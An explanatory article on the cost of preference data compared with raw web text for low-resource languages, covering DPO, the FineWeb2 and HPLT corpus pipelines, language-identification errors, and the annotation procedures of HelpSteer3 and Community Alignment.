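# Preference data for low-resource languages: why it costs so much more than raw text, and what researchers use instead

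## Raw text and human comparisons as training data

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most data. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token of unlabelled text, such as web pages, books and news, to which nobody has attached a judgement. In later stages, developers train the model to answer in ways people want, often using comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Preference data is a collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

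Raw text and human comparisons are both distributed very unequally across the world's languages. Software can gather text in well over a thousand languages, but a comparison needs a person who reads the language and has time to judge. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models built in Switzerland and pretrained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. For the later stages of training, the project had data in 149 languages. That count includes written examples of good answers as well as comparisons, so at most 149 languages had comparisons.

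### Text that contains its own targets

Take the sentence "The river floods every spring". Put a start marker in front of it and it becomes five small prediction exercises: given the marker, predict "The"; given "The", predict "river"; given "The river", predict "floods"; and so on to the end. The correct answer to each exercise is already on the page, because it is whatever the writer wrote next. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the training loss as a sum over these positions. In its simplest form it is

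$$\mathrm{Loss}_\theta(x_0,\dots,x_m) = -\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_0,\dots,x_i)$$

Here $x_0$ is the start marker, $x_1$ to $x_m$ are the tokens of the text, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. $\Pr_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_0,\dots,x_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given all tokens up to position $i$. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to make this sum small over the whole collection of texts.

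This procedure uses no annotators. Xiao and Zhu call it self-supervised learning because the supervision comes from the data itself. The formula works the same way for Somali as for English, provided that developers can find Somali text.

To predict the next token well, a model has to learn spelling, grammar, vocabulary and many facts. Xiao and Zhu credit next-token prediction at scale with giving models broad linguistic and world knowledge. But the next-token loss doesn't measure which continuation a reader would want. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers.

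Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed how much difference the later stages of training can make. They started with OpenAI's GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for part of a set of about 13,000 mostly English prompts and ranked the model's outputs on a set of about 33,000. After training on both, a 1.3-billion-parameter version produced answers that the labellers preferred to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Because the experiment combined demonstrations with comparisons, the improvement cannot be attributed to the comparisons alone.

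### One comparison, from prompt to loss

Suppose somebody asks a model how to keep weevils out of stored maize. The developers have the model generate two answers, and an annotator compares them, and may rate the difference on a graded scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers usually discard the grades afterwards and keep only which answer won. This leaves a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ consisting of the prompt, the winning response and the losing response.

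Lambert points out that the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative, and a model can still learn from a pair in which both are wrong. He says comparisons are practical to collect because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He also notes that comparisons work best when both responses come from the model in training or a close relative of it, so a set of comparisons becomes somewhat less useful as models change. Web text, such as a page of Somali news, stays useful for later models.

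To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov and colleagues also adopt. Call the two responses A and B. The chance that a person picks A is then

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are scores for how good each response is as an answer to the prompt. Nobody observes these scores, so training has to infer them from the choices. Dividing through gives a probability of $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.85 gives about 70%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The model gives each response a single score for all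 annotators, so if two groups have opposite tastes, their disagreement looks the same as indifference.

One way to use the assumption is to train a reward model, a second network $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ that scores each response. Its loss is the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the collected comparisons. This loss falls as the network scores winners further above losers. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Ouyang and colleagues used this method.

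Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. They began from a known result about the penalised objective: for any reward, the best possible language model has a closed formula, and one can turn the formula round to express the reward through the language model. The rearranged version contains an awkward term, a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is too expensive to compute. But the term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so when Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from the other, the term cancels. The result is the loss for Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

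$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big), \quad\text{where}\quad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The sum runs over the $N$ comparisons in the preference data $\mathcal{D}$, and the logarithm $g$ appears twice for each, once for the winning response and once for the losing one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. When training starts, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are zero, and each comparison contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the winning response becomes more probable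 relative to the reference and the losing one becomes less probable. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round; when Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model's text could degenerate. The same two fractions can also be used to compute a reward from a finished DPO model, and some of the cheaper methods for other languages use this.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, reports using between 150,000 and 260,000 preference pairs per model, with a version of the DPO loss that divides each logarithm by the length of the response. Adding pairs improved performance up to a point that varied by task, then reduced it.

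### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little machine-readable text or labelled data, however many people speak it. Bhojpuri, for example, has many speakers in India but very little digitised text (Serene Joshua, explainer in *The Indian Express*, 2026).

The standard classification of languages by available data comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes, using the number of Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text and the number of entries in the dataset catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association to measure labelled data. The table's count for class 3 comes from *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which reprints the classes with plainer descriptions.

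| Class | Name | Data situation | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually no text or labelled data | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Greenlandic |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
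| 4 | The Underdogs | Text comparable to class 5, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

Classes 0 and 1 together include 97% of the languages and have about two billion speakers. The number of speakers varies widely within a class: Breton, with 210,000, and Kabyle, with 5.6 million, are both in class 1. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, which has around 29 million native speakers, with Somali, which has around 18 million. But at the time, Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500, while the dataset catalogues held 69 items for Dutch and 2 for Somali.

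The scheme is out of date in some respects. Wikipedia is a small part of the web, and *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for measuring the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead, if software has identified the languages correctly. An early multilingual model, mBERT, was trained on roughly 100 gigabytes of Wikipedia text, while its successor, XLM-R, was trained on 2.4 terabytes from Common Crawl.

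The labelled axis is the bigger problem for preference data because it counts datasets of every type, such as translated sentences or questions with answers. A Korean translation corpus doesn't show which of two chatbot replies a Korean speaker would prefer. A language could therefore be in class 3 or 4 and have no comparisons at all. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, describe preference data as abundant in English and scarce in other languages, with annotation scarcest and most expensive in low-resource ones. The shortage of comparisons extends much further up the table than the shortage of text.

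### How much one label carries

The following calculation illustrates the difference between the two kinds of data, using round numbers rather than measurements.

A web page of 1,000 tokens gives about 1,000 prediction targets. A comparison gives one label with two possible values, and such a label carries at most 1 bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It carries less if annotators make mistakes. Suppose that either answer is equally likely to be the better one and that the label is right 70% of the time. The information left is 1 minus the binary entropy of 0.7:

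$$1 - H(0.7) = 1 + 0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 1 - 0.88 = 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

At that rate, it takes eight or nine comparisons to convey one bit. By the same measure, a token on the page to which the model had given a probability of one in eight carries 3 bits. If the page averaged 3 bits a token, an illustrative figure, it would carry as much information as about 25,000 noisy comparisons. The text of the two responses doesn't make up the difference, because the model wrote it and only the label came from a person.

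The 70% figure is realistic. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid labellers comparing summaries agreed with one another 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a subset of the data they also agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and taking the majority vote of three labellers raised this to 77%. But "right" is a loose standard here, because the researchers agreed among themselves only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs.

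A web page may contain as many bits as 25,000 comparisons without being as useful for training. Bits measure how much a source narrows down the possibilities, not whether the narrowing matters. If pretraining has already given a model the ability to write both clear and rambling answers, a small amount of data can be enough to shift it towards the clear ones.

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. *LIMA* tested this by tuning a pretrained model on just 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses. Because these were demonstrations rather than comparisons, the result applies to preference data only by analogy.

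In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) stated the hypothesis precisely, in terms of the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to a pretrained model. The program might contain a compressed prompt, a few compressed training examples or a small set of extra parameters. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, their pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Following precise instructions took much longer programs, slightly over 1.25 megabytes, to reach the best scores. These lengths don't measure the cost of collecting data, because they count only the finished program and not the data used to find it.

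Other evidence suggests that small datasets can fall short. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared 1,000 general chat examples with 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as mathematics, and found that the task-specific ones taught the task far better. A model tuned only for style could win a judge's preference while getting more of the problems wrong. Very small sets of preference pairs can also have almost no effect. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) applied DPO to a small model that wrote sonnets. The score on a text-overlap measure rose by 0.19 points with 97 pairs and by 0.28 with 65, but did not rise with 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts. The study attributes the weak results to the small size of both the model and the dataset.

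So "a few comparisons" means few relative to the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, and their large effect depends on the model having already learned something they can redirect. This is a particular worry for low-resource languages. The striking results of Vergara-Browne and colleagues involve mathematics, instructions in English, and translation from English into French. In a language where pretraining included very little text, a model may not have a good answer for a comparison to favour, and no amount of preference data would fix that quickly.

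Many languages fall in between, with enough text for pretraining but no human comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues reported an encouraging early result, that their model sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English although its fine-tuning data contained very few examples of them. To get preference data in a language that has none, developers can pay speakers to compare responses or ask them to volunteer. When neither is practical, they can translate English comparisons, use another model as the judge, or try to transfer what a model has learned from English preferences.

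## Collecting web text in a thousand languages

Open projects that need text in many languages usually start from Common Crawl, which publishes its archive of web pages in large snapshots. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from the AI company Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL turned 96 snapshots, from summer 2013 to April 2024, into a 20-terabyte corpus of about 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages. The corpus contains no English because an earlier one, FineWeb, already covered it. The team adapted FineWeb's procedure to every other language that software could recognise.

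### From crawled pages to a corpus

A snapshot stores pages as raw HTML, including menus and code. The team dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, extracted the readable text with a program called trafilatura, and set aside every document that a classifier identified as English. That removed about 40% of the documents.

Next, software had to identify the language of each remaining document. Large neural classifiers are too slow for billions of pages, so most projects use simpler ones that work from short sequences of letters. Penedo and colleagues chose GlotLID, which covers 1,880 languages, over the 176-language classifier used for the English corpus. The classifier limits which languages the corpus can cover, since text in a language it has no label for is either dropped or mislabeled as another language. In trial runs, models trained on text sorted by GlotLID were better for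 higher-resource languages and slightly worse for lower-resource ones. The team accepted the weaker results in return for wider coverage.

The classifier also gives each label a confidence score. A single cut-off works badly across languages, because scores run lower for a language with a close relative. The team therefore computed a threshold $t$ for each language from its own scores:

$$t = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \mathrm{Med}(X) - \sigma(X)\}\}$$

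Here $X$ is the set of confidence scores for documents with that label, $\mathrm{Med}$ is the median and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The threshold is one standard deviation below the median, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. It was 0.9 for Russian and only 0.3 for Swahili, which still removed about 64% of the documents labelled Swahili. Removing them raised the average benchmark score of a Swahili test model from 8.8% to 10.9%.

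Crawls pick up the same text many times, so the team grouped near-identical documents by their overlapping five-word sequences and kept one from each group, along with a count of the copies. Pages that appeared only once, and pages with an enormous number of copies, failed the later quality filters more often than pages in between. For training, the team repeated documents from the best groups up to ten times.

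The last step removes junk, such as pages with too many repeated lines or too few words. Rules tuned on English work poorly in other languages, since Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones and German words have more. Penedo and colleagues tried several ways of converting the English limits. One was to set each language's limit so that it removed the same fraction of text as the English limit removed from English. Another was to set the limit so that it removed exactly 10% of a reference text, such as the language's Wikipedia. No method worked best for every type of rule, so the final recipe combines three of them.

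Each document also had to contain at least two of its language's most common words. This check failed at first for Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers and little presence online. Language identification had labeled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, but most of it was English and German. The check removed very little of it because the team had taken the word list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where many articles are English text that somebody copied over to translate later, so the list was full of English words. Filtering with a new list from a cleaned version of that Wikipedia removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

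### Testing the filters without reading the text

The team couldn't read a thousand languages, so they judged each step by its effect on models. They picked nine test languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each proposed step, they trained pairs of 1.46-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether their data had gone through it, then compared their benchmark scores. Choosing the filter limits alone took 207 models, each trained on 29 billion tokens.

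The team also tested 197 candidate benchmarks and kept the 84 whose scores rose fairly steadily during training, ended clearly above guessing and varied little between runs with different random seeds. They then tried the finished recipe on German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese, which they had not used in designing it. FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages tested in total. In some languages, a corpus that specialists had built for that language alone did better than FineWeb2.

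Swahili and Telugu were the lowest-resource languages in these tests, and both are among the 80 largest in the corpus. Most of the others lacked either suitable benchmarks or enough text to train a test model, so the claim that the filters help with them is an extrapolation.

### How fast the volume falls

FineWeb2 covers 1,868 language-script pairs, counting Uzbek in Cyrillic and Uzbek in Latin script separately. The rows below come from the published list of the 80 largest pairs.

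| Rank | Language | Documents | Words | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russian | 699 million | 589 billion | 5.82 TB |
| 2 | Mandarin Chinese | 636 million | 544 billion | 2.42 TB |
| 6 | French | 360 million | 221 billion | 1.11 TB |
| 28 | Hindi | 22 million | 11 billion | 121 GB |
| 51 | Telugu | 2.0 million | 891 million | 14.4 GB |
| 74 | Swahili | 1.2 million | 570 million | 3.1 GB |
| 80 | Central Kurdish | 555,000 | 236 million | 2.4 GB |

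Size in bytes overstates the amount of text in some scripts, because a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and an unaccented Latin letter takes one. Measured in words, Russian has about 2,500 times as much text as Central Kurdish, and almost 1,800 other language-script pairs have less than Central Kurdish. Only 203 pairs have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer.

More crawling helps some languages but not others. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) combines Common Crawl with crawls from the Internet Archive, starting from 7.2 petabytes of raw data. The resulting corpus has about 13 trillion non-English tokens, compared with 4.9 trillion in FineWeb2 when counted with the same tokeniser. It has 3.2 billion Basque tokens, up from 1.5 billion in FineWeb2, but about the same amount of Norwegian. HPLT 3.0 covers just under 200 language-script pairs, so it adds nothing for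 most of the languages in FineWeb2.

### Why one more language costs so little

Somali journalists write news for Somali readers, and a developer who trains on it pays only for storage and processing. Much of the processing is the same for every language. To add a language, Penedo and colleagues needed a label in the classifier, some reference text for the statistics and a program that splits text into words. Where no such program existed, they used one from a closely related language, so the Italian word-splitter also handles Sicilian and Neapolitan.

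The team had to process almost 100 snapshots and train hundreds of models, but they did this work once for all 1,868 language-script pairs. Little of it required people to read text. Native speakers gave feedback on some languages, and for three low-resource languages they labelled random samples of 2,000 documents each, from a corpus of 5 billion. Preference data requires much more human reading, because people have to read every pair of responses being compared.

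### Text in the wrong language

Collecting web text this cheaply depends on software recognising the language, which becomes harder as a language gets rarer. In the Common Crawl snapshot CC-MAIN-2026-30, English accounts for about 40.6% of pages with an identified main language and Assamese for 0.0046%, according to a sponsored article in the Indian newspaper Mint. Common Crawl's detector recognises 160 languages, according to its statistics page on Hugging Face, so most of the world's languages have no measured share.

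Penedo and colleagues use a formula that shows why a small share leads to mislabelling:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{x \cdot \text{recall}}{x \cdot \text{recall} + (1-x)\cdot \text{fpr}}$$

Precision is the fraction of documents with a given label that are actually in that language. $x$ is the language's true share of the crawl, recall is the fraction of its documents that the classifier catches, and fpr, the false positive rate, is the fraction of all other documents that wrongly get the label. If $x$ is the Assamese share, and a classifier catches 95% of real Assamese pages but mislabels one in every 1,000 other pages as Assamese, precision is about 4%. With the same error rates, precision for English would be 99.8%. To raise Assamese precision above 80%, the classifier could mislabel only about one in 100,000 other pages. These error rates are illustrative, but the problem is general, and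 it is worst for a small language closely related to a large one.

The FineWeb2 team tried to fix this with word lists. For each language, they collected words with more than 85% of their occurrences in that language, then measured how many documents contained none of them. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents had none of the listed words. The team removed those documents unless the web address suggested that the page was in the right language (for Nigerian Pidgin, an address containing "naija" was enough).

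Native speakers labelled samples to check how well this worked. Precision rose from 69% to 95% for Bavarian and from 2% to 27% for Gilaki, a language spoken in northern Iran, so nearly three-quarters of the remaining Gilaki text was still in another language. For Moroccan Arabic, precision rose from 1.75% to 4.14%. Moroccan Arabic is 60th by size in the released corpus, with 2.4 million documents, more than Afrikaans. If the audited precision applies to the whole set, fewer than 100,000 of those documents are in Moroccan Arabic. Gilaki had one of the worst contamination scores, so these figures don't describe a typical language, but they are a reason to doubt the published sizes. The corpus also lists more text for Middle High German, which was used from roughly 1050 to 1500, than for Swahili. Digitised manuscripts may account for some of that, but mislabelling seems a likelier explanation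 for much of it.

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues audited web-crawled multilingual datasets in *Quality at a Glance* (2021), and newer corpora still need such audits. For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers read samples in 23 languages, with an average of 348 documents per language. In most languages, at most a few percent of documents were in the wrong language. But in the Bosnian set, between 66% and 75% were in the wrong language, mostly Serbian, and in the Asturian set, between 19% and 31% were, often Spanish. Yoruba was the only African language checked, because the team could check only languages for which it had annotators.

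Those annotators also marked "unnatural" text, such as lists of search keywords and obvious machine translation. One Czech reader marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another marked 1%. So annotators can disagree even on rough judgements of raw text.

Better language identification will take more human labelling. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) is a test set for language identification on web text in 109 languages. Common Crawl reports that community members annotated more than 350,000 lines to build it.

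### Translated pages, scripture and speech

A document can be in the right language and still be poor evidence of how people use that language. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) examined text that appears on the web in many languages. The translations were poor, which suggests that machines produced them. This material made up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. The content also appeared to be skewed towards poor English pages that were machine-translated in bulk into many languages.

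FineWeb2's filters measure repetition, word length, punctuation and vocabulary, so a well-formed machine translation can pass them all. A model trained on such pages learns translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text, and picks up the errors of older translation systems. Some projects add translated text deliberately. Oepen and colleagues machine-translated high-quality English documents to create extra pretraining data for underrepresented languages. This let them choose the source text, but the wording is still machine-generated.

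Much of the web text in the smallest languages comes from the Bible. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs, over half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, and the Bible accounts for most of this. Penedo and colleagues explain that many languages have little else online, and that the classifier was often trained on a language's Bible translation because no other clean text existed, so it is best at finding similar text. HPLT 3.0 removes duplicates more thoroughly than its predecessor, which reduced the number of languages with at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia from more than 20 to seven. Biblical pages still make up more than half of the documents in up to 25 of its languages.

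Everyday speech is missing even where there is a fair amount of text. Joshua notes that text in India's regional languages consists largely of legislation, government documents and news, which differ from the way people talk. A model trained on it may handle a court notice well but struggle with a farmer's typed question. Where people mostly speak one language and write in another, conversational text in the spoken language may not exist for a crawler to find.

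### Permission

The people who wrote these pages did not write them as training data, and most were never asked for permission. Common Crawl's crawler respects robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell crawlers to stay away. But someone who posts a poem on a forum has no say in the forum's robots.txt, and an owner who has never heard of the file has not given consent by leaving it out.

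Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb2 under a permissive database licence. The licence covers the collection, but copyright in the individual pages stays with whoever already held it. If most of the text in a small language comes from two or three Bible publishers, a single objection could remove most of that language's corpus.

### Easier to get, but still scarce

FineWeb2 has 1,000 documents or fewer for 1,394 of its language-script pairs, about three-quarters of the total. At the average length of a Swahili document in the corpus, 1,000 documents would total less than half a million words, about the length of a handful of novels.

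Text is much easier to obtain than comparisons, but it isn't plentiful in most languages, and collecting more also takes people. Since late 2024, Common Crawl has asked volunteers for the addresses of non-English websites for its crawler to visit. At one count, 67 people had supplied just over 4,700 addresses, and 42 of the project's language files still needed review by a native speaker.

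## Paying people to compare answers: HelpSteer3 and Community Alignment

The most direct way to get preference data in a language is to pay people who speak it to compare responses. AI companies do this routinely but publish little about it, and Lambert calls it one of the most opaque parts of training from human feedback. Two large projects have published their comparisons and a detailed account of how they collected them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from NVIDIA with 40,476 samples, including a multilingual subset of 8,063. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English.

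Both projects worked in widely used languages, with large budgets and professional vendors, so their procedures show roughly what paid comparison requires under good conditions.

### From a prompt to a label

Wang and colleagues took their multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 90,000 ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, shared by users. A prompt might be an Indonesian speaker's request for help writing a letter to a landlord. They gave each prompt to two different models from a set of 17. In conversations with several turns, they replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with replies from these models. They also removed unsafe content and personal information.

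An annotator first decides whether the item is suitable. Under the guidelines, annotators must skip prompts that ask for medical or legal advice, contain a phone number, depend on events after July 2024 or require fluency in a third language. If the item passes, the annotator rates each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and explains each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. Annotators may use a search engine to check facts but may not use AI tools.

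Under the guidelines, a response to a Chinese prompt loses 2 points for coherence if it is in English and 4 if it is in Japanese. The penalty for English is smaller on the assumption that the user also knows English. That assumption would be much less safe for speakers of many low-resource languages.

The annotator then compares the two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, but the annotator can declare that neither response is valid. The annotator also explains the choice in 10 to 50 words of English.

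Three to five people do all of this independently. To turn their grades into one label, Wang and colleagues kept the three that agreed most, discarded the sample if those three were still more than 2 points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to the nearest whole number. A single vote of "neither response is valid" was enough to remove the sample. These invented votes show how the rules work:

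| Votes | How the rules apply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, −1, −3 | 2, 2 and 1 agree most, and their average is 1.67 | 2 |
| 1, 1, −1 | The grades are 2 points apart, and their average is 0.33 | 0 (a tie) |
| 2, 2, −1 | The grades are 3 points apart | Discarded |
| 2, 1, neither valid | One annotator rejected both responses | Discarded |

Ties stay in the published dataset, but Wang and colleagues didn't use them to train reward models. So three people can each read a conversation and two responses and write at least 110 words without producing any training data for the reward models.

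### How much the annotators agreed

Wang and colleagues measured annotator agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one annotator gave grade $i$ and another gave grade $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the same grades were paired at random. A disagreement between −3 and 3 counts 36 times as much as one between 1 and 2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The multilingual subset scored 0.857, while the English subsets for general tasks, science and code scored between 0.894 and 0.897.

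These high scores describe the data after filtering, which removes disagreement and can produce a high kappa by itself. Suppose that three annotators each pick one of the six grades at random and the project discards every sample whose grades are more than 2 points apart. The project would discard about 72% of the samples, and kappa for the remaining 28% would be about 0.83.

The real annotators were not guessing. The best reward models trained on the dataset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about 10 percentage points above the previous best. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model gives the better response a higher score, but it covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of the multilingual labels. The share of samples that the filter removed in each language would be more informative than kappa.

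Multilingual annotators also gave more cautious grades. Labels clustered around −2 and 2 in the English subsets, but around zero in the multilingual subset. Wang and colleagues suggest that Translated, the vendor for the multilingual subset, may have trained its annotators differently from Scale AI, the vendor for the other subsets. Another possibility they raise is that the ShareGPT prompts were easier, so the two responses differed less. Either way, a larger share of the multilingual labels is probably ties or near-ties, and ties don't help train a reward model.

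### What is left for Indonesian

The multilingual subset covers 13 languages. Chinese has 30.2% of the samples, or about 2,430, and Korean has 10.4%, or about 840. Vietnamese and Dutch have about 190 each. Indonesian has the fewest, with 2.1%, or about 170 samples before removing ties.

That is very little data for training. *Olmo 3* reported at least 150,000 preference pairs per model, and the small sonnet-writing model described earlier barely improved with 97. A developer could use 170 good samples to check a model's Indonesian, or add them to a larger multilingual mixture, but could hardly teach a model Indonesian preferences with them alone. Indonesian is in class 3 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, which ranks it above almost all of the world's languages. Swahili has 1.2 million documents in FineWeb2 but no samples in HelpSteer3-Preference.

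HelpSteer3 includes no African languages, and a lack of annotators isn't the only explanation. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on the dataset, and the multilingual group included people in Benin, Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania. But Wang and colleagues chose languages in proportion to the prompts in ShareGPT, so the selection depended on which languages people had used with an early ChatGPT in conversations they then shared. ChatGPT worked less well in most languages at the time, so its weakness in a language may have helped keep that language out of a dataset meant to improve later models.

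### Responses that differ enough to compare

HelpSteer3 gave annotators detailed rules about what makes a response good so that they would agree. Community Alignment was designed to record how people differ, so it told annotators to rely only on their own opinions and kept each person's choices separate instead of averaging them.

Community Alignment was built with 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, working in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each annotator chose the best of four responses, then continued the conversation for up to three more turns. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons. Some conversations began with one of 1,146 prompts that a model wrote in English and professionals translated into the other languages. In others, annotators wrote about something that mattered to them. At least ten people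 judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same responses.

Comparing responses only reveals differences in taste if the responses differ in ways people care about. To test this, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the five countries, 15,000 in total. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses each. In most sets, the responses varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists had found in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression.

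People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, but the 21 language models in the study did not. In English, the models almost always gave secular responses that favoured self-expression, and these matched only 41% of people's preference scores. On average across models, a set of four independently generated responses contained a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. An annotator with traditional values would often have had no suitable response to choose.

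Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy, which they call negatively correlated sampling. They asked one model to write several responses at once, representing diverse values. Traditional responses then appeared in 60% of sets and survival-oriented ones in 53%. For Community Alignment, they generated responses this way with Llama-3.3-70B, but also included one ordinary response in the first turn.

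They tested the effect on training with prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset that is 99% English. A judge based on GPT-4o picked the response closer to a chosen value, and they trained models on its choices. When the target was traditional values, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO achieved the following win rates against its original version:

| How the candidate responses were produced | Win rate |
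|---|---|
| Independently, by one model | 48.9% |
| Independently, by 21 models | 56.3% |
| Together, by one model told to vary the values | 81.2% |

A win rate of 50% means no change. The same judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate responses and doesn't measure what people would prefer. For a paid project, the result suggests that better candidates can make each comparison more useful at almost no extra cost. But the method needs a model that can write four sensible and distinct responses in the language.

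### Differences between people and between countries

The survey found similar distributions of preferences in the five countries. The two value dimensions separated people within each country but did not explain variation between countries. Two people in France could easily differ more than the average French and Brazilian respondents did, so a project can't assume that a few people hired in each country are representative.

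Zhang and colleagues think the similarity may come from the prompts, which covered everyday matters such as travel and writing. They also dropped a few prompts that they thought would not transfer between cultures, such as one about the American SAT exam. The World Values Survey, by contrast, includes questions about God and abortion, and its answers differ between countries. Preferences could differ much more between countries on questions about religion, law or safety.

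This finding gives some support to borrowing preferences from other languages, at least for tastes in everyday advice, but not to borrowing judgements about the language itself. Professional translators had made every response in the survey fluent, so participants never had to choose between natural and clumsy Hindi, a choice that requires a Hindi speaker. The wide variation within countries also means that three annotators can't represent everybody who speaks a language.

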